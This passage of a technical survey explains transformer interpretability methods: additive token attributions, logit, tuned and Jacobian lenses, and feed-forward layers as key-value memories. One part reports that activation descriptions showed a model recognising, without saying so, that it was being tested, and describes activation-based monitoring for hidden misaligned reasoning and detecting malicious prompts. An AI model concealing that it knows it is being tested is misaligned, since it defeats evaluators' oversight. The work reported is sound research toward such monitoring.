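Keeping only the 10% of words that DecompX ranked highest reduced accuracy by just 2.6 points from 92.9%. DecompX outperforms GlobEnc and ALTI partly because it includes the classifier, which they ignore. Removing the classifier from the analysis hurt its results more than removing the feed-forward layers did. But even without the classifier, feed-forward layers and biases, carrying vectors from layer to layer still did better than GlobEnc.

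Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, used integrated gradients to divide the output of each neuron. For a function with $f(0) = 0$ and a starting point of zero, the share of input $z_k$ is

$$z_k \int_0^1 f'(\alpha z)\, d\alpha = z_k\, \frac{f(z) - f(0)}{z} = \theta z_k$$

This is the same straight line as in DecompX. The two groups gave different reasons for it, but their formulas are the same except for the biases.

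Kobayashi and colleagues used their method to study single layers. A feed-forward layer cannot move information between positions, but it can change how much each token contributes to the mix that attention has already produced. To measure this, they ranked the contributions of all token pairs before and after the layer, and subtracted the rank correlation from 1. The change averaged 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2. Contributions between pieces of the same word and between words of a fixed expression were among those that grew most.

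Much of this change disappears within the layer or at the next normalisation. In most layers, the vector that bypasses the feed-forward layer is more than twice as long as the feed-forward output. The changes are also concentrated in a few dimensions that the normalisation shrinks. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of dimensions with the smallest normalisation weights, the average change fell to 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2.

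### Equally exact sums that disagree

Using a straight line is only one way to divide a non-linear function's output among tokens. Suppose a neuron replaces negative numbers with zero, and two tokens contribute 2 and −3. The total is −1, so the output is 0.

| Rule | First token | Second token | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line or integrated gradients | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep the inputs and add a correction | 2 | −3 | 1 |
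| Shapley value | 1 | −1 | 0 |

All three rows add up to the correct output, so a correct total cannot show which rule is correct. Under the first rule, neither token had any effect, although the neuron would have output 2 without the second token. Mickus and colleagues mention the second rule as a possible way to treat feed-forward layers. The Shapley value, from game theory, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change each one makes.

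Biases raise the same problem, since they belong to no token. The norm-based analyses mostly leave them out, and Mickus and colleagues give them a separate term. DecompX divides each bias among the tokens in proportion to $|b \cdot z_k|$, the absolute value of the dot product between the bias and each token's vector. Modarressi and colleagues give a rationale for this rule but say others are possible. The rule had only a slight effect on faithfulness, but it was needed to make the shares add up to the class scores.

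Even the treatment of the mean in layer normalisation varies. Kobayashi and colleagues subtract each term's mean from the term itself, while Mickus and colleagues put all the subtracted means into the bias term. The totals are identical, but the 23% that Mickus and colleagues report for biases depends partly on this choice.

The rule that turns vectors into scores also affects the result. In the earlier example of two tokens that contribute (5, 0) and (−5, 1), norms give them nearly equal shares of the output (0, 1), while the dot-product measure gives everything to the second token. ALTI's formula gives both tokens a score of zero, so normalizing the scores means dividing zero by zero. Such complete cancellation is extreme, but partial cancellation is common enough that the measures can rank real tokens differently.

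*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) describes a method that sets a token's value vector to zero in one layer and measures how much the layer's output changes, rather than dividing the output among tokens. The measurement includes the feed-forward layer without approximation, but the effects of separate removals need not add up to the whole. In the neuron example, removing the first token changes nothing and removing the second raises the output by 2.

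### Information flow routes

Most of these methods rank input words, but in *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) use the same sums to find the parts of a model that matter for a prediction. They treat hidden states as the nodes of a graph, and attention heads, feed-forward layers and residual connections as the edges. They work backwards from the final hidden state and keep only edges whose ALTI score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04.

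They compared the routes with circuits that other researchers had found in GPT-2 Small by activation patching, which replaces internal vectors with those from a contrasting text. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes included most of that circuit's heads, along with others that are important for almost any text, such as heads that attend to the previous token. Processing 50 examples took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method.

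Ferrando and Voita also argue that patching is fragile because its results depend on the contrasting text. Another circuit completes "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a larger number. The same heads remained important when the contrasting year ended in 01, but became less important when it ended in 00. This is a good reason to choose contrasts carefully, since a year after 1701 still has to be larger. But they measured this effect by contrasting their own scores, so the problem affects any such comparison, not just patching.

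Scores also depend on how finely one divides the model. Ferrando and Voita found feed-forward layers to be more important than attention heads. They attribute this partly to splitting attention into heads but leaving each feed-forward layer whole. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used both routes and patching. According to the study, routes need no matched pairs of texts but tend to give larger circuits with more generic components.

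Neither the routes nor the earlier methods explain how the model computes its answer. Ferrando and Voita could call some heads "name movers" because patching experiments had already established what those heads do. Elhage and colleagues used a head's output-value map to find which tokens the head makes more likely. ALTI and the routes use the same map but reduce its output to a single number. DecompX comes closer because it assigns each word a signed effect on each class, but it does not identify the operation that produced the effect.

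The additive methods also hold the attention weights fixed, so they have the same limitation as the frozen sum over paths. They credit a token for any content that a head carries forward from it, but not for its effect on where the head attends.

Most of this work developed within the academic literature. The 2021 paper by Kobayashi and colleagues preceded the framework paper. GlobEnc, ALTI and DecompX cite the academic work on rollout and norms but not Elhage and colleagues, while the 2023 paper on feed-forward blocks cites Elhage and colleagues as well. Ferrando and Voita draw on both lines of work, taking the term "residual stream" from Elhage and colleagues and the sum over tokens from Kobayashi and colleagues. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025), which studies how a language model's components change during training, cites information flow routes alongside research on circuits.

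## Reading hidden states as predictions over the vocabulary

The additive methods trace a hidden state back to the input words. One can also look in the other direction and ask which output words it favours. A model multiplies its last hidden state by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get its token scores. Vocabulary projection means multiplying some other internal vector by the same matrix. For the hidden state $h_l$ after layer $l$ of a pre-norm model, this gives a probability for every token:

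$$p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_l)\big)$$

Here LN is the model's final normalisation. Researchers call this use of vocabulary projection the logit lens. It needs no training and produces a list of words for every layer and position, whether or not the list is meaningful.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens and hidden states with two entries. The rows of $W_U$ are (2, 0) for "tea", (0, 2) for "coffee" and (−1, −1) for "the". Halfway through the model the state is (1, 0.5), and the later layers add (−0.5, 1). Leaving out the normalisation, the logits are:

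| Vector | tea | coffee | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| State halfway through, (1, 0.5) | 2 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Added by later layers, (−0.5, 1) | −1 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Final state, (0.5, 1.5) | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The softmax turns the first row into a 72% probability for "tea" and the last row into 88% for "coffee". So the model's prediction halfway through is "tea", and the later layers change it to "coffee".

The last row is the sum of the other two. A logit lens reading is therefore the part of the final logits that comes directly from the state so far, apart from the divisor used in normalisation. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe the reading as the formula for the final logits with the updates of all later layers set to zero.

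But the sum holds even when the reading is meaningless. Suppose the model rotated its state 180 degrees halfway through, and the next layer rotated it back before doing anything else. The state would then be (−1, −0.5), with logits of −2, −1 and 1.5, and the lens would give "the" a probability of 90%. The later layers would add (1.5, 2) and arrive at the same final state. A model could rotate its vectors like this at every layer without losing information or changing its final predictions, and vocabulary projection would fail throughout.

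### Early exit

Engineers predicted from intermediate layers to save computation. If the prediction halfway through the model is already the final one, an early-exit model can skip the remaining layers.

Another reason to make predictions from intermediate layers was that it helped deep networks learn. *Character-Level Language Modeling with Deeper Self-Attention* (Al-Rfou, Choe and colleagues, 2018) did this in a 64-layer transformer by adding auxiliary losses that trained those layers to predict the next character. *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (Elbayad, Gu and colleagues, 2020) then trained translation models that can predict a word from any layer of the decoder, the part that writes the translation. On German–English translation, these models matched a standard transformer while using less than a quarter of the decoder layers. Later systems such as DeeBERT and CALM also rely on the observation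 that easy examples need less computation than difficult ones, as Belrose and colleagues summarise it.

Early-exit models turn intermediate states into words, so the operation was familiar in engineering by 2020. But their intermediate layers make good predictions because they are trained to. If all layers share one output matrix, the training loss directly penalises rotating the vectors between layers. Early-exit models therefore could not show whether an ordinary model, trained only on its final output, has readable intermediate states.

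### The logit lens on GPT-2

In the LessWrong post *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020) applied the output matrix of the largest GPT-2 model to its intermediate hidden states. The model has 48 layers, and each hidden state has 1,600 entries. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so the vectors at both ends of the model can be interpreted as tokens. The experiment tested whether the vectors in between can be interpreted this way too.

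The main test text was part of the GPT-3 paper's abstract. In the earliest layers, the top token was sometimes nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better ones. After "an aut", the top token was at first "oreceptor" and later the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it changed from "million" to a comma, although the text continues with "billion". In most cases, the model's final top token already ranked high by the middle layers.

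The input token, by contrast, disappeared almost at once. nostalgebraist used the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same, to measure how far each layer's distribution was from the final one. After a single layer, the distribution was more like the final output than like the input. The post suggests that this happens so early because GPT has a fixed number of layers in which to turn each token into a prediction of the next one.

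Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, proposed measuring everything against the input as well. KL divergence is not a true distance, so a jump away from the input that is large on one scale need not be large on another. By their measure, the jump was still fast but much smaller. Input tokens often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000, so the model had not discarded them entirely.

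When a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top-ranked prediction only in the last few layers. At its first occurrence, "plasma" kept an unusually high rank through the layers. nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare tokens so that later layers can copy them, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the other text did not fit this explanation.

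All this evidence comes from plots of a few passages in one family of models, and the post gives no average over a large body of text. nostalgebraist had not seen the observation made elsewhere and compared it to the Universal Transformer, in which one block repeatedly revises a guess. Within a year, academic researchers studying feed-forward layers also compared the predictions of successive layers.

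### Why the vectors stay readable

nostalgebraist gave two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't rotate its vectors. The first is the residual connection. Each layer computes $x + f(x)$, so keeping the state as it is requires only $f(x) = 0$. For the half turn in the example above, the layer would have to output $f(x) = -2x$, which is a larger vector than the state itself.

The second is weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights during training. If the size of an update is proportional to the weights that produce it, one layer that changes the state by 1 incurs a penalty of 1, while ten layers that each change it by 0.1 incur a total penalty of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1. Weight decay therefore favours many small changes over one large one.

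These reasons explain gradual refinement in a stable set of coordinates, but they also imply that the early layers should resemble the input for a while, as nostalgebraist had expected. The sudden change after the first layer remained unexplained.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) later gave more direct evidence for the stable coordinates. It reports that neurons in the language models studied write to the residual stream in an approximately fixed basis across layers. This fits the first explanation but doesn't show that residual connections or weight decay cause the stability.

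### Models on which the lens fails

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the lens on other models, with up to 2.7 billion parameters. It extracted little of use from GPT-Neo, an open imitation of GPT-3. A variant that keeps the model's last layer, and skips only the layers between it and the hidden state being read, helped somewhat. Even so, Belrose and colleagues show an example in which the largest GPT-Neo yields no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

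They found similar problems in BLOOM, a multilingual model, and in the smallest version of Meta's OPT. In more than half the layers of these two models, the top token was often the input token rather than a plausible next word. In GPT-2, by contrast, the input token almost never appeared. The same method can evidently extract different kinds of information from different models, and a reader can't tell which kind from the top token alone.

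The lens is also biased. Belrose and colleagues compared its average probabilities over a large body of text with those of the final layer. For most layers of GPT-Neo, the KL divergence between the two was 4 to 5 bits. Roughly, the lens underestimated the probability of the tokens that the final layer predicts by a factor of 16 to 32. On the same measure, two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

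The bias undermines the common description of readings from successive layers as a belief that the model updates. A rational agent's beliefs should not change in a predictable direction, but anyone who knows the lens's bias can predict which tokens will, on average, become more probable at later layers.

Part of the problem is that the lens replaces all later updates with zero, although their average may be far from zero. In the three-token example, if the later layers add (−0.5, 1) to every state whatever the text, then every halfway reading underestimates "coffee". Hidden states also change in form from layer to layer. In the largest Pythia model, an early layer introduces two entries with extremely large variation, and the statistical pattern of the other entries drifts steadily with depth. *Lenses* (2024), a course chapter by Goswami and Bompilwar, lists the lens's three main limitations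 as its failures on other models, this bias and this drift.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected both problems with an affine map for each layer, meaning a matrix and a constant vector:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

The vector $b_l$ stands in for the average of the missing updates, and $A_l$ translates from the coordinates of layer $l$ to those of the last layer. Training left the model itself unchanged and fitted each map so that its predictions matched the model's final ones. It didn't use the correct next token, so it didn't reward the map for finding information that the model doesn't use in its output.

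The maps start as the identity and train for 250 steps on about 65 million tokens in total. Training a full set takes less than an hour on eight GPUs. Each map is also much smaller than a new output matrix would be. In the largest GPT-2 model, $A_l$ has 2.6 million entries and $W_U$ has 80 million.

On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. It also worked on BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Maps trained for one layer usually worked on neighbouring layers, and maps trained on Meta's LLaMA worked nearly as well on Vicuna, a chatbot derived from it.

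The tuned lens could still make better predictions by using information that plays no role in the model. Belrose and colleagues therefore searched for the directions in the hidden state that affect the lens most. They replaced the state's value along each direction with the average value, then did the same inside the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

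In a second test, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from another text, and checked whether the lens's predictions shifted in the same way as the model's. The shifts agreed more in later layers, and somewhat more for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

The practical results are more mixed. Belrose and colleagues used the sequence of tuned-lens predictions to detect prompts that contain a malicious instruction. Detection was almost perfect on five of nine tasks, but a simpler method that uses the hidden states of one middle layer did better overall, and the tuned lens beat it on only one task. They also counted how many layers a model needs before its top answer stops changing, and compared this with how late in training the model learned the answer. The correlation was positive on all 11 tasks they report, and higher than with the logit lens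 on 8 of them.

### Intermediate steps and final answers

The tuned lens can miss the model's intermediate computations because its maps learn to match the final output. In the three-token example, it would learn $b = (-0.5, 1)$ and predict "coffee" halfway through, even though the state at that point favours "tea".

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They proposed a different correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It measures how much a small change to a hidden state would change the final hidden states, at the same position and at later ones, and averages this over about a thousand texts:

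$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{l,\,t}}\right]_{t' \ge t}, \qquad p_l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ is the identity matrix. In the half-turn version of the example, the later layers turn the state back, so $J_l$ is minus the identity. Multiplying (−1, −0.5) by it restores (1, 0.5), which again reads as "tea". Adding the same vector to every state doesn't affect a derivative, so the (−0.5, 1) that makes the tuned lens read "coffee" has no effect on the J-lens.

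One prompt required Sonnet 4.5 to work out a planet before giving its colour. With the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues saw "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" in the lower ones. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model, with "Mars" appearing only further down its list of predictions. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the first third of the model, the tuned lens improves on the logit lens almost entirely through the vector $b_l$, which is the same for every text, so its better predictions there don't show that it extracts more from the hidden state.

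The tuned lens is the best of the three at predicting the model's output, and the J-lens is the worst in most layers. But on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept, the J-lens recovered the concept most often and the tuned lens least often. A lens can therefore predict the output well and still often miss the intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues consider the plain logit lens very useful in practice because it captures much of the same content in the later layers.

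### Readable and used

If a hidden state favours "tea", it directly raises the logit of "tea" through the residual connection. This follows from the algebra, but later layers may cancel the effect. Belrose and colleagues repeated an experiment by Halawi and colleagues in which the prompt contains examples with wrong answers. In BLOOM and GPT-Neo, correct answers could be read from an intermediate layer with accuracy well above chance, although the models' final predictions were no better than guessing.

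Gurnee and colleagues tested whether later layers compute with a concept that can be read from a hidden state by exchanging one concept for another inside the model. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and "spider" appears in the J-lens while the model computes the answer, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When they replaced the state's component along the "spider" direction with a component of equal size along the "ant" direction, the model answered "6". Across 50 such questions with randomly chosen replacements, the answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases.

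Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the model than exchanging the answers, by about 17% of the model's depth. The model therefore uses the concept before it has computed the answer, which is evidence against the explanation that the "spider" direction has its effect because it contains some of the answer "8".

J-lens directions come from derivatives of the output, so we would expect them to influence it. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also built a vector for each concept without the lens, by averaging hidden states over prompts that imply the concept. They split each vector into a part that a few J-lens directions can express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but exchanging it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Exchanging the remainder changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they kept the concept's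 J-lens directions at their normal values.

These results are strong evidence that the model uses some readable concepts. An experiment on passages in Spanish and other languages shows that other concepts are readable even though the model doesn't use them. A second experiment, on passages with lines of a fixed width, shows that the model also uses some information that isn't readable.

| Task | Readable with the J-lens | Effect of exchanging the concept |
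|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | "Spanish" | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Name an author who wrote in it | "Spanish" | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | "Spanish" | None, the text stays Spanish |
| Detect a sentence in another language | "Spanish" | None |
| State the width of the lines | Numbers | "46" becomes "65" |
| Continue the text with lines of that width | No numbers | None |

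Reading hidden states as words can turn up words the model isn't using for its task, and can miss information it has. When Sonnet 4.5 continues a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appears in the reading but has no effect on the task. When it breaks lines at the right width, it must represent the width somehow, but no number appears in the reading.

In these cases, the unembedding matrix's output still contains the information. GPT-2's largest version produces 50,257 scores from 1,600 numbers, so in general one could recover the whole normalised state from the full list of scores. But people look only at the top few tokens, and information that doesn't line up with any one token is spread over thousands of scores, so it doesn't show up there. In Sonnet 4.5, the few J-lens directions active at any moment account for at most 10% of the variation in the hidden state.

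*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* argues that we should expect to find intermediate steps in the residual stream, because later layers can only access earlier results there. That seems right, but these results need not resemble words. The review also has to assume that models represent them as directions, which is a separate hypothesis.

### From single tokens to sentences

Many variants of the lens have appeared since then, and *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) uses a family tree to explain them. Neuronpedia demonstrates the J-lens on Qwen, an open model, using the spider question. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, October 2026) describes a J++ lens, which groups similar hidden states, computes a separate Jacobian for each group and gives little weight to the noisy ones. It recovers intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens but is still a single matrix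 per layer.

All these lenses produce lists of tokens, but many concepts take more than one token to express. For a text about blackmail, the closest token the J-lens produced was "black". Gurnee and colleagues recovered the whole word by averaging hidden states from passages in which it was about to appear, but this requires choosing the vocabulary in advance.

Other tools use a language model to describe a hidden state in words. Patchscopes, for example, inserts the state into a second prompt in place of a word and lets a model continue the text. Goswami and Bompilwar give an example where the continuation identified a state from an early layer as the UK, a country. They note that when the output makes no sense, the cause may be the original state, the second prompt or the model that completes it. In December 2025 Anthropic presented activation oracles, language models trained to answer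 questions about their own hidden states.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first describes a hidden state in text, and the second tries to reconstruct the state from the description alone. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is more accurate. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had recognised, but not said, that it was being tested, and other methods supported these findings.

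Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. Gurnee and colleagues explain that the first copy could invent details and the second could learn to use them. A sentence is easier to understand than a list of tokens, but it comes from another trained model, whereas the logit lens only multiplies by a matrix the model already has. The same experiments are therefore still needed to find out whether the model uses what the sentence describes.

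Anthropic's interpretability team now gives priority to detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write out. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey announced a shift from trying to explain networks completely to safety uses that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

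## Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

Lens readings show that a model's prediction changes from layer to layer, but not which components change it. Feed-forward layers are an obvious place to look because they hold most of the parameters, yet most academic work before 2021 concentrated on attention. One academic account treats every neuron in these layers as an entry in a memory. The neuron's key vector detects a pattern in the text, and the model retrieves the neuron's value vector when that pattern occurs.

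### From memory networks to transformers

In 2015 Sukhbaatar, Szlam, Weston and Fergus published the end-to-end memory network, a neural network with a separate memory. To answer a question about a story, it compares a vector for the question with a key for each sentence. A softmax turns the scores into shares, and the output is the weighted average of the sentences' values. Here is the formula next to that of a feed-forward layer without biases:

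$$\mathrm{Memory}(x) = \sum_u \frac{\exp(k_u \cdot x)}{\sum_m \exp(k_m \cdot x)}\, v_u \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_u f(k_u \cdot x)\, v_u$$

The formulas differ only in how they turn scores into coefficients. The memory network uses a softmax, while the feed-forward layer applies $f$ to each score separately. For two entries, and an $f$ that replaces negative numbers with zero, the coefficients are:

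| Scores | Memory network | Feed-forward layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 2 and 1 |
| −1 and −2 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0 and 0 |

A memory network always returns a full average, even when nothing matches well, whereas a feed-forward layer can return nothing. The layer therefore doesn't need a default entry like the separator token that BERT's attention heads use. In the story example, the memory network computes its memories from the input, but a feed-forward layer's keys and values are weights that stay fixed after training.

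*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber, 2022) traces the comparison between feed-forward layers and key-value memories to an appendix titled "Two feedforward Layers = Attention over Parameter" in the third version of the original transformer paper (Vaswani et al., 2017).

Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, used the comparison to design a new architecture. They removed the feed-forward layers and gave each attention head $N$ extra pairs of keys and values, called persistent vectors, which are the same for every text. A single softmax covers both the words of the text and the persistent vectors. Each of the $H$ heads has $N$ keys and $N$ values of length $d/H$, for a total of $2Nd$ parameters, as many as in a feed-forward layer with $N$ neurons.

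On Wikipedia text, models with up to 36 of these layers performed about as well as standard transformers. Attention over fixed vectors can therefore replace a feed-forward layer. But because the replacement has to be trained from scratch, the result doesn't show what the neurons of an ordinary transformer have learned.

### Patterns that activate the keys

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) made the same criticism and examined an ordinary transformer instead. Their model had 16 layers and 247 million parameters and was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. Each layer had 4,096 neurons, so there were 65,536 keys to study.

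The researchers sampled ten keys per layer, 160 in all. For each key, they computed the corresponding neuron's activation after every word of every sentence in the training text, and collected the 25 prefixes (beginnings of sentences) that activated it most. Graduate students in natural language processing looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 prefixes, and labelled each pattern as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

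The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. These are some of the keys:

| Layer | Pattern in the prefixes |
|---|---|
| 1 | End with "substitutes" |
| 6 | Military, and end with "base" or "bases" |
| 10 | Something is part of a group |
| 13 | End inside a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7" |
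| 16 | Television series |

Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9 and semantic ones in layers 10 to 16. Geva and colleagues checked this on 1,600 other keys by deleting one word from each prefix and measuring how much the activation changed. Deleting the last word changed the activation more than deleting the first, but deleting the last word had less effect in the upper layers, consistent with those keys depending less on exact wording.

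One key in layer 5 has a loose pattern. It responds to the spelling of a word, which makes it easy to describe, but it is not a memory of anything in particular. Of its 25 prefixes, 21 end with "press", which refers to pushing a button in some, to journalists in others, and to a wrestling move in one. Another prefix is about news, and the remaining three fit no pattern.

The method also covers only the strongest activations. Geva and colleagues found that a typical text activates 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons. An average neuron must therefore be active on at least a tenth of all prefixes, or roughly ten million in this training text. The students saw only 25 of them. The students also didn't label any keys from an untrained model. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the patterns come from training and how many would appear for almost any direction in the space of hidden states,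 since similar texts tend to have similar vectors.

### Next words in the values

If a neuron stores what follows a pattern, its value vector should favour the token that comes next. Geva and colleagues multiplied each value vector by the unembedding matrix and took the highest-scoring token. The neuron's activation doesn't affect this choice, because it multiplies every score by the same positive number. They compared this token with the one that followed the prefix that activated the neuron most strongly.

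In layers 1 to 10, a value vector's top-ranked token almost never matched the token that followed the training prefix that most activated its key. From layer 11 the agreement rose quickly, up to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary of about 270,000. Even when the following token did not rank first, it tended to rank higher in the upper layers.

The random baseline treats all tokens as equally likely, which makes the 3.5% agreement rate look more impressive than it is. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty in English, so guessing "the" for every neuron might do about as well. A better test, which Geva and colleagues did not report, would pair each value with another neuron's prefix and measure how far agreement falls.

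Some individual neurons are more convincing. One value in layer 15 predicts "part", which was the next word in 92% of the 50 prefixes that activated the neuron most, such as "owing in large". Another predicts "each", which came next in 68% of them. A test of how common such neurons are used the 100 values that gave the highest probability to a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, the predicted token came next in at least one of the 50 strongest prefixes. The other 54 had no match, although one match in 50 is a low standard and these values made the strongest predictions.

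### How memories combine

A layer adds up many value vectors at once, and the sum can favour a word that none of them favours. Suppose two active neurons contribute these scores:

| | dog | pet | cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Second value | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The values favour "dog" and "cat", but the layer as a whole favours "pet".

Geva and colleagues measured how often a layer's top token differs from the top token of every value in that layer, using 4,000 prefixes from text the model had not seen in training. In every layer, this happened for at least about 68% of prefixes. When at least one value did match, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" 60% of the time, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens 43% of the time. Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may store very common patterns. Some matches may also be coincidence,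 since at least one of a layer's 4,096 values is fairly likely to have "the" as its top token anyway.

The layer's output then joins the residual stream. Geva and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to the stream at each layer, as the logit lens does. In the bottom few layers, the resulting top token already matched the model's final prediction in about a third of cases, and the share rose rapidly from layer 10. They describe these predictions as determined early, which may be too strong, because a match does not show that later layers had no effect on the final prediction.

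A feed-forward layer's output, taken alone, usually had a different top token from the residual stream, but adding that output rarely changed the stream's top token. When the top token did change, the new one was usually a third token rather than the layer's own. Geva and colleagues suggest that feed-forward layers may work partly as a veto, making the leading candidate less likely so that another token replaces it. They also examined 100 such changes in the last layer. In 66 of them the new word was unrelated in meaning to the old one, as when "people" became "same", and in 34 it was related, as when "gastric" became "stomach".

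### What the word "memory" adds

These experiments support a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. Most sampled keys respond most strongly to texts that have something in common, and a minority of values in the upper layers give the highest score to a word that fits those texts. An agreement rate of 3.5% is about 140 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, which is too few to show that feed-forward layers in general store patterns together with their next words.

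But the low figure isn't strong evidence against a broader kind of memory. A neuron in layer 3 may store information useful in layer 8 that doesn't correspond to any word, or that the unembedding matrix can't decode so early in the model. Geva and colleagues offered the second explanation for the near-zero agreement in the lower layers.

The algebra can't settle the matter either, because it applies to far more than feed-forward layers. Irie and colleagues show that every linear layer trained by gradient descent is a key-value memory of its training data. For a layer $y = Wx$, each training step adds to $W$ the product of an error signal $e_t$ and the input $x_t$ that the layer received. After $T$ steps, the layer's output for a new input is

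$$Wx = W_0 x + \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t \cdot x)\, e_t$$

where $W_0$ holds the starting weights. The keys are the past inputs and the values are the past errors.

They tested this form on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, recording all 384,000 inputs to each layer during training. For each test image, they added up the coefficients of the training images in each class. When the network classified an image correctly, the class with the largest total in the last layer matched its answer 85% of the time. They also tested a language model of the older LSTM type. For a sentence about a warship, the training passages with the largest coefficients were about other warships.

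This is literally a memory, but finding it requires a record of the whole training run. It also shows that the same weights can be divided into keys and values in more than one way. Being able to write a layer as a memory is therefore weak evidence that its individual neurons are meaningful entries.

### Locating and editing facts

A stronger test is to change a supposed memory and see whether the model's answer changes. In 2021 Dai and colleagues did this in BERT with facts such as the capital of a country. They used integrated gradients to find the neurons that contributed most to the right answer across several phrasings of the same fact, and called them knowledge neurons. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by roughly 30% on average, and doubling them raised it by about as much. So a few neurons can influence BERT's recall of a fact, but in most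 cases recall doesn't depend on them completely.

ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022, edits a fact by changing the weights. They first added noise to the name of the subject in a prompt, so that GPT-2 lost the answer, and then restored single hidden states to see which ones brought it back. The results pointed to the feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the subject's name. ROME therefore edits the second matrix $W_2$ of one such layer. Let $k$ be the vector of all the layer's activations when the model reads "Eiffel Tower", and let $v$ be an output that would make the model place the tower in Rome. In its simplest form, the edit is

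$$W_2' = W_2 + \frac{(v - W_2 k)\, k^\top}{k \cdot k}$$

Multiplying the new matrix by $k$ gives exactly $v$. The output for a vector at right angles to $k$ is unchanged, but the outputs for other vectors change in proportion to their overlap with $k$. ROME reduces this side effect by accounting for which activation vectors are common in ordinary text.

Geva and colleagues use "key" to mean the input weights of one neuron, whereas in ROME it means the pattern of activation across thousands of neurons. ROME's success is therefore evidence that one can write an association into a feed-forward layer, but not that single neurons store facts.

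Critics questioned whether a successful edit even shows where the model had stored the original fact. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that the layers where restoring hidden states mattered most were not reliably the best ones to edit, and that edits often worked well in other layers. In 2024, Niu and colleagues applied the same kinds of methods to grammar, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. They could locate and edit these grammatical patterns much as one can with facts, and argued that the layers store patterns of wording rather than knowledge. That conclusion depends on what counts as knowledge. Hase and colleagues' objection is harder to answer, because an edit can succeed in any layer that can override the answer, wherever the answer came from.

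### The circuits authors' difficulty

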